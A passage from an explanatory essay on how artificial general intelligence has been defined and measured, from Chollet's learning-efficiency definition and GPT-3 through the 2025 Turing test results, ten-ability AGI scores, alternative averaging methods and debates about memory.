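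They suggested a separate term, "efficient intelligence", for the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. Suppose one program scores 500 on an intelligence test for computers while running on 5,000 machines, and another scores 100 on a single machine. The first is more intelligent, but the second is more efficiently intelligent because it scores 100 points per machine rather than 0.1. Someone trying to solve a famous mathematical problem may prefer the first, but a small company that needs help with its correspondence would almost certainly choose the second.

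### Chollet: learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Deep Blue's designers built in knowledge when they set the values of thousands of chess features by hand, while DeepMind gave AlphaZero enormous amounts of practice. Both machines played superb chess, but we can infer little from that skill about how they would cope with something new.

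Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Three quantities determine the efficiency:

- Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts to learn the task. Evolution supplies some of them to people, and programmers supply them to machines.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning.
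- Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from anything the system has met in training.

Leaving out the finer details, a system's score on a task at which it reaches a given level of skill is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. Suppose two systems become equally good at the same unfamiliar card game, with a generalisation difficulty of 1. The first had 2 units of priors and needed 98 units of experience, so it scores 1/100. The second had 20 units of priors and needed only 5 of experience, so it scores 1/25. The second is four times as intelligent on this task, although a spectator couldn't tell their play apart.

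Chollet's full formulas use the same notion of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He therefore also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change such as every enclosed space turning yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

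ARC controls for priors by using only basic ideas that people learn in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers couldn't train on them. Recent AI systems have scored very well on later versions, but AGI Society notes that the test's organisers don't consider a perfect score proof of AGI.

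Chollet's measure matters to a customer when the work changes. Digital had to keep paying people to rewrite XCON as new products came out, and a system that could learn each new product from its manual would have saved most of that expense. A bank that only needs a machine to read cheques might reasonably not care whether it took millions of examples to learn.

The bigger difference is that Chollet's definition does not take into account how much computing a system uses. Under his definition, a system that learned a rule from three examples would be an efficient learner even if it used a warehouse full of chips for a week, but it would not be efficient in Goertzel and Pennachin's sense.

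### Comparison with general intelligent action

Newell and Simon had required intelligence with the same scope as a human's, in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Later proposals kept different parts of this standard.

| Proposal | Does it keep the human scale? | Which resources count? |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligent action (1976) | Yes, the scope of human action | Speed and complexity, without figures |
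| Gubrud's AGI (1997) | Yes, in industry and war | Speed, compared with the brain |
| Employment test (2005) | Yes, all paid work | None |
| Legg and Hutter's measure (2007) | No, all computable environments | None |
| Coffee test (2012 rules) | Yes, but only one chore | None |
| Chollet's definition (2019) | Yes, for human-like intelligence | Prior knowledge and experience, but not computing |

The employment test is the closest to civil use, but it would need to require that the same system do every job and to limit what each job may cost. Even then, it would be laborious. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that any definition based on what a system can do requires an ever-growing set of tests, whereas one based on learning has an obvious measure, how quickly a system adapts to a new task.

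### Are people general?

Most of these proposals treat people as the model of general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin, who promoted the term AGI, doubted this and wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general". Much of it serves tasks that mattered during human evolution, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. For example, most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. They can also solve many less natural problems, but only by slow methods such as mathematics and programming.

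Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They accuse researchers of circular reasoning for defining generality by what people can do and then declaring people general. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time. He is excellent compared with other people but hopeless against a good program, which they take to show that humans as a species are bad at chess. They argue that people fail to notice such limits because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

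The chess example shows less than they claim, because it is about performance, not generality. Carlsen plays worse than the program, but he could learn to keep accounts and the program couldn't. Echolocation, another of their examples, is better evidence, because bats do it well and people mostly can't.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time, memory or data, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

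Both arguments apply to far more than people. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap home computer could also carry out any computation, so being able to do so in principle doesn't make people special. Nor are people specialised because they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the number of different rules for sorting those sets into two groups has 309 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern and can only be memorised case by case. With a few hundred questions, most rules would be too long for any machine of realistic size to store. People do badly on such problems, but so would every other possible intelligence.

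Goertzel writes that no real system will ever be totally general, but that some can be more general than others. Chollet similarly calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider limited generality a contradiction in terms, but ordinary usage supports Chollet, since a doctor can be called a general practitioner without being able to perform brain surgery.

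They are right that the human range is an arbitrary place to stop, since people do some valuable tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds, poorly or not at all. This is one of their reasons for proposing that the field give up AGI as its goal. But Newell and Simon, who never claimed that people could solve every kind of problem, asked for human scope because they wanted machines to act on people's behalf. Employers have already divided their work into jobs that people can do, so a machine with the human range could take on those jobs, however specialised that range may be.

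## 2020 to 2025: Language models between narrow and general

In 2020 GPT-3 could attempt a surprising share of the cognitive tasks people do, although OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, had trained it on only one seemingly narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. It could translate, do sums, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories without being reprogrammed for each one.

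### How predicting the next word led to other skills

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training penalises the model by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi", and "Nairobi" is a single token. The penalty is 1 if the model gave "Nairobi" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 if it gave it 0.9. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty over billions of tokens.

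Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but the training text covers almost everything people write about. Predicting "Nairobi" after "The capital of Kenya is" takes some geography. Predicting what follows a French sentence and the words "which means in English" takes some translation, and predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" takes some arithmetic. None of these skills is trained separately. A model can memorise some of the answers, but there is far too much text to memorise all of it, so training favours weights that work for whole classes of cases. AlphaZero was trained only to win board games, so it did not learn skills such as translation.

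A user still has to draw the right skill out of the model through the prompt, the text that the model continues. If a prompt lists "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" and ends with "apple:", the most likely next word is "pomme". The model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found part of the mechanism. Some components of a model look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In small models, they showed that these components caused much of the in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was indirect.

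### GPT-3 and Gato

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model. On one set of trivia questions, it got 64% right with no examples in the prompt, 68% with one example and 71% with more. After seeing some worked sums, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but got about 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right.

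GPT-3 does not seem to have simply memorised the three-digit additions in its test. Researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of them and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

GPT-3 was much weaker than specialised systems on many tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, it averaged 72 with 32 examples of each task in the prompt, while the best system trained specifically for those tests scored 89. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Newell's trade-off between generality and power still held, but the general system was now close enough to the specialised ones to be useful.

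GPT-3 was also awkward to use because it was trained to continue text. It might respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI therefore trained later versions on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to GPT-3's, even when it had less than a hundredth as many weights. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used the same approach.

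DeepMind tried a different route to generality with Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna, Parisotto and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers converted all the data into tokens, including camera images, button presses and the movements of the arm's joints. They then trained Gato to predict the next word or action in recordings of those tasks. Most of the recordings came from specialised programs that already did the tasks well.

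Gato used one set of weights for 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least halfway between random play and the expert it had learned from. About 250 of the tasks came from one family of 3D games, so they were less varied than the total suggests. Gato generally needed further training to do a new task, and in one of four tests, a boxing game, its earlier training gave it no advantage.

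GPT-3 was more general than Gato by Goertzel's test, which measures how much rework a new task requires, although GPT-3 could neither see nor move. Gato's makers had chosen and recorded its 604 tasks, whereas a GPT-3 user could describe a task that nobody at OpenAI had thought of and get an attempt at it. The user could do this in ordinary English, while the General Problem Solver had needed somebody to translate each puzzle into its own notation. GPT-3 did not fit the old division between narrow and general AI, because its training was narrow but people could use it for a broad range of tasks.

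### Microsoft's study of GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much stronger than its earlier models. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had been testing an early version for months. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues (2023) published the results as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI.

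In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Microsoft researchers mostly avoided standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the answers in training. Instead they invented unusual tasks and followed up on the responses, much as a psychologist might. They asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. They had GPT-4, which had trained on text, draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top.

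The 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning, and learning quickly and from experience. GPT-4 fell short on planning, and it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. It also failed at some very simple tasks, such as calculating *A* × *B* + *C* × *D* with single-digit numbers, where it was right only 58% of the time when it answered immediately. When it wrote out the steps first, it got every answer right with numbers up to 40.

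Critics objected to the evidence more than to the examples. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments, because only Microsoft and OpenAI had that version of GPT-4. The training data, which OpenAI kept secret, may also have included tasks similar to those that looked new. The programmer Horace He found that the released GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy contest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Bubeck and colleagues had partly addressed this concern by testing GPT-4 on 100 programming problems published after its training. It solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as human users of the site that hosted the problems.

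That test is better evidence than the unicorn drawing, which shows only that GPT-4 could do something once. Anyone who wants to rely on GPT-4 needs to know how often it succeeds, and on which kinds of task. The team acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal. The word "incomplete" in its verdict was also important, because an AGI that can't learn from experience fails several earlier definitions.

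### "AGI is already here"

In October 2023, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

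Their argument ran as follows:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers chose and trained it for, however many there are. (Gato would be narrow by this standard.)
2. Leading language models cover almost any topic, many tasks, dozens of languages, and often images or sound as well as text.
3. They can also do tasks that appear nowhere in their training, if a user describes the task or gives a few examples. One of the essay's examples is finding "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate".
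4. Generality is what distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, so these models are AGI.
5. Their mistakes are flaws for later models to reduce, as later computers improved on ENIAC.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also denied that general intelligence appears suddenly as models grow. They cited research that attributes the apparent jumps in some skills to all-or-nothing marking. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. At 50% accuracy per digit, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. At 90% it is right 59% of the time, and at 99% about 95%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden leap when partly correct answers get no credit.

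In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused them of moving the goalposts. Two of the reply's arguments are weak. One is that a mechanism can prove useful for other purposes without being intelligent, as graphics chips did when people used them to train neural networks. But engineers had to write new software for the chips, while a language model needs only a description of the new task. The other is that if these models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything. That doesn't follow because, as Simon had already explained, a company may prefer a specialised machine for predictable work even when a general one could do it.

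A much better objection is that the models are unreliable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and somebody can score. Marcus answered that they couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing facts, even though their training text presumably included instructions for these tasks. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, agreed that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

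Morris and colleagues, who count only tasks that a system does well enough, made the same objection. It defeats step 4 of the argument as it stood in 2023, because the models could attempt many kinds of task but succeeded at far fewer. Marcus's particular examples dated quickly as models improved, and any objection that relies on a list of failures can be weakened by the next model. Step 3 has held up better. The ability to take on a task from a description was a real advance over MYCIN, Deep Blue and AlphaZero, whatever one calls it.

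### Levels of AGI

If generality and performance both matter, a system needs two ratings. Morris and colleagues arranged them as a grid. These are some of their placements as of September 2023, which they called approximate:

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: No AI | **Calculator** | People doing small jobs through a website |
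| Level 1: Emerging (at least equal to an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based programs | **ChatGPT** |
| Level 2: Competent (at least the median skilled adult) | Siri | None yet |
| Level 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| Level 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Level 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | **AlphaZero** | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

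Much of the disagreement about whether AGI had arrived comes from defining it at different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 and most earlier definitions at Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4. Two people in 2023 could therefore agree on what ChatGPT could do while one said AGI existed and the other said it was three levels away.

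The grid is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues didn't specify a set of tasks or a pass mark. They did expect that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not all of them. A system's rating can also be lower in ordinary use, and the lower rating is the one that matters for civil use. They estimated that DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, was Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people didn't know how to word their requests to get the best results.

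The grid also puts a program that plays one game in the same column as a voice assistant that sets alarms, plays music and reports the weather. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* replaces the two columns with a scale, on the grounds that nobody can forecast a system's effects without knowing how narrow or general it is. Above zero, the scale has five grades:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game.
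- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- G.5: all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo G.1 and the original ChatGPT-3.5 G.3. G.3 seems to describe ChatGPT better than either "narrow" or "general". The scale also clarifies the dispute, since believers in AGI were in effect claiming G.4 for systems that sceptics would have rated G.3.

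The finer scale requires a system to "operate successfully" in each domain but doesn't specify how well it must perform, which was the question that divided Marcus from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. It also doesn't make learning a separate requirement, whereas Morris and colleagues do. Gato might therefore earn G.3 for captioning images and moving a robot arm, even though it was trained on both tasks. A sensible assessment would use the five grades for breadth and the percentiles for performance, and test separately whether the system can learn.

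### The Turing test of 2025

By 2025 a language model had also passed the Turing test in its original 1950 form, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report running the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. They first released their results in March 2025.

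Each interrogator had five minutes to question both witnesses on a split screen. Participants played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. The researchers told some of the models to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it had those instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

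Interrogators had to choose between the person and the machine, so the people who played against GPT-4.5 were judged to be the human only 27% of the time. The 67% human score often given in accounts of this experiment comes from an earlier one. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each interrogator talk to a single witness and judge whether it was human. Real people passed 67% of the time and GPT-4 54%. Both scores could exceed half because the witnesses weren't competing.

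Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen later repeated the three-party test with 15-minute conversations. GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, so the earlier result was not just due to hurried questioning.

The result still showed little about general intelligence, largely because of what the interrogators chose to ask. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but by 2025 a quick correct answer was a reason to suspect a machine. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A model had to hide some of its abilities to win, so Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

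Even as a test of imitation, the result depended on the instructions the model received. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 only to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information, it won just 36% of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen observed that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. That is a significant weakness in a candidate for general intelligence, because someone else had already solved part of the problem for it. Jones and Bergen replied that every program needs some kind of instructions. This is fair, but an office worker usually needs fewer.

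Four other academics at the same university went further. Johnson, who writes for UC San Diego, reported that they had argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, and presented Turing's imagined future as having come true. Morris and colleagues had rejected the Turing test as a measure of AGI in 2023 because it often shows how easy people are to fool. The test also doesn't require the machine to finish a piece of work, such as issuing a refund, which may matter more to a customer than whether the assistant is human.

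## 2025 and 2026: Scoring AI against human abilities

A machine can pass for a person in conversation and still be unable to do much of what people do. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover the whole range by dividing human intelligence into ten abilities and testing AI systems on each. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. The results add up to an AGI score between 0% and 100%, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

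The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which has influenced almost every major intelligence test given to individuals. For over a century, researchers have given people batteries of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who can repeat a long string of digits can usually repeat a long list of words, both tasks probably depend on the same ability. The model has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze. These make up broad abilities, such as visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

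### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability ten points and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the difference between nominal and real interest rates | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
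| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
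| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has smaller parts, most worth one or two points, and many parts have a pass mark. A system gets both points for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. In pattern puzzles, a system gets no points for doing worse than the average person, one for beating the average, and two for reaching the 90th percentile. It takes the puzzles once in words and once as pictures. It gets another point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning.

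Pass marks make the scores easier to assign but hide partial ability. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that it got 70.8% on a set of spatial puzzles on which people average 88.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice, which they made to reward breadth. Keeping a beat and judging music, combined, therefore count for as much as understanding what other people believe. The scores also depend partly on judgement, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may do the marking. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

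GPT-5's 30-point lead came mostly from reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision and reading. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas quickly but lost all four points for accuracy because they often invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers more than 30% of the time on a test of obscure factual questions without internet access.

Neither model scored any points for storing new memories. Testers have to start a new session, turn off external tools, and ask about something the system encountered earlier, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Most people would find the questions easy, or at least fair, such as recalling the name that goes with a face, the plot of a short story, or a user's standing request to use a particular kind of comma. GPT-5's weights stayed fixed after training, so nothing it encountered in one session changed the knowledge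 available to it in the next.

### Newer models and the remaining gaps

These scores are now old. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models. The following month, AGI Society reviewed the evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found strong results in several areas that researchers associate with general intelligence, but no direct tests in others. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues connect with the card-sorting task, so it would probably win the point that GPT-5 missed on that task. That is only one point out of 100, and such partial evidence is not enough to calculate a total for Astra.

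Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, reviewed GPT-5's gaps with Hiscott. They expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all of them. They weren't very worried even about the worst visual result, where the best models did barely better than chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible. But they thought memory storage needed a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

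Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Memory storage is worth ten points, so even a model with full marks on everything else would need more than half of them to score above 95%.

### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90% and seem close to AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes changing how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness, even though one missing part, such as an engine's fuel pump, can stop a whole system from working.

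Fourati used the generalised mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls further, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters.

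A system that scores 90 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81. Its geometric mean is 0, because that mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, and a single zero makes the product 0. If the weakest score rises to 30, the arithmetic mean increases by three points to 84, while the geometric mean increases from 0 to about 81.

| Measure | Nine scores of 90 and one of 0 | Nine scores of 90 and one of 30 |
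|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 81 | 84 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 73 | 83 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 75 |
| Fourati's combined score | 32 | 80 |

The combined score in the last row is the average of the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Fourati chose it because the arithmetic mean is too lenient and the other means can hide real progress. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24%, down from the earlier figure of 58%.

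Fourati reported a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 after replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. With the zeros left in, the geometric mean is 0. The result depends mostly on which number is substituted. In the example above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks would give a geometric mean of 23, while a thousandth would give 46. The combined score is much less sensitive to the substitution, and GPT-5 would still get about 22 without it.

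Fourati also argued that the lower scores fit other evidence, since GPT-5 had scored between 10% and 18% on a hard reasoning test, closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. A harder or easier test would have produced a different percentage, which could have been used to support a different score.

A bigger problem is that some gaps rule out general intelligence and others don't. A blind person might score zero for visual processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would deny that the person has general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. Fourati found that GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60% to almost nothing if the geometric mean is also applied within that ability, because GPT-5 could transcribe speech but failed at rhythm and music. Many people are also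 bad at music. Fourati was right that an average can't show whether a system is general, but no formula can show which gaps matter without some knowledge of the work the system will do.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a different list of ten abilities. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning, holding back an impulse and switching approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

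This list separates learning from memory. A system that can't take in a new fact has failed to learn, while one that takes it in but loses it a week later has failed to remember. Speed isn't on the list, because it depends partly on chips and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every faculty.

They complained that earlier schemes lacked solid comparisons with people. A pass mark of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing what people score. Their remedy is to give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, testers then calculate the percentage of those people the system beats. They don't combine the results into a total, so a system's excellent reasoning can't mask its lack of memory.

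The sample sets a lower bar than the Levels of AGI, which compare a system with people skilled at each task, but few people would clear it in every faculty. Half of the sample beats the median in any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, and with a typical correlation of 0.5 the figure would be roughly one in eleven. A machine just above the median in every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most of the people it was compared with.

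So far the framework is only a plan for measurement, and the paper's three example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged that existing tests weren't good enough, because they left large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because many of the better ones were public, so models might have trained on the answers. When they announced the framework, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to get new tests built.

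### Do human tests work on machines?

Intelligence tests are useful because people's abilities tend to go together, so somebody who does well on an hour of puzzles will probably cope with many tasks that weren't in the test. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. An employer who assumed from its mathematics score that it could also remember last week's meeting would be wrong.

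There is, however, some evidence that abilities rise together across models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that models trained with more computing tend to do better on many kinds of test at once. This pattern helps to rank models against one another, but it doesn't show that a model with one human-level ability has the rest.

The same test can also measure different things in people and machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when given written descriptions instead. A low score from a person would normally suggest weak reasoning, but for these models it mostly reflected trouble interpreting the pictures. Similarly, models did much worse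 on some ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a change that a person would hardly notice.

Psychologists usually design tests to tell people apart, so they have little reason to include questions that every adult gets right. A machine might fail those questions, and Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that are easy for people as well as hard ones. They also expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and some machine abilities to have no human equivalent. A language model, for example, takes in text directly, without having to see the letters.

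Human psychology therefore provides a good checklist of faculties, but not yet a way to predict how a machine will do at work. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real tasks.

### Do notes count as memory?

Developers commonly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a long record of earlier work into its input, or by storing documents outside the model and having software retrieve the relevant ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call both "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Rereading a long record every time takes a lot of computation, the model may lose track of what matters in it, and the record outgrows the space available after days or weeks of work. Retrieval finds facts in a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider it a substitute for learning from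 experience. They suggest instead a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. This is a poor example, because a dated log would solve the problem. A system that kept written notes could also look up much of what the definition's memory tests cover, such as a phone number, a shopping list, a cipher or the order of two conversations. Tasks like these account for more than half of the ten points. Testers must turn off external tools, but it is unclear whether a built-in notebook counts as one, so two careful testers could give the same product quite different scores.

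Burnell and colleagues take the opposite approach and stay "agnostic" about how a system's memory works. They test the whole product, so they ask how much it retains, how accurately and for how long. But if the machine may use a notebook, the people in the comparison should have one too, and reciting a limerick two days later then tests little. Their approach is still better for civil use. A customer who calls about a refund wants the assistant to have the details of last week's call, and doesn't care whether they were stored in its weights or in a file.

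A system that relies on notes must decide without help what to write down, find it again at the right moment and replace it when it goes out of date. The information that software carries over can greatly affect results even within a single test. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Notes are much less good at storing skill. As the Dreyfuses argued, experts can't put everything they know into rules. An experienced bookkeeper could write down that a supplier never charges for delivery, but not the skill of spotting a false invoice. So a system with good notes has the kind of memory most customers need, but it may still be no more skilled at handling its thousandth invoice than its first.

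### Fast learning instead of human breadth

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They would stop comparing machines with people's present abilities altogether. A system with this kind of intelligence can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The main measure is how quickly it learns a new task.

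Their case for it runs as follows:

1. Any real system has limited computing, data and energy.
2. Whatever it spends on one task is unavailable for others, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks can usually do them better than one that tries to cover everything.
3. Competition rewards the better performer. Animals adapt to a particular way of life, companies to a particular market, and customers will likewise drop an AI system that is too expensive or inaccurate for their purpose.
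4. AI will therefore tend to specialise, and the most useful quality is the ability to specialise quickly in whatever is needed next.

Step 2 isn't always true, because what a system learns from one task often helps with another. Training language models on all kinds of text, for example, gave them skills that nobody had trained separately. A specialist in contracts also has to understand ordinary English. The argument is stronger once a system has that common background, and Goldfeder and colleagues favour models that start with it. These models would learn general knowledge from unlabelled data, be able to predict how the world will respond to an action, and then specialise.

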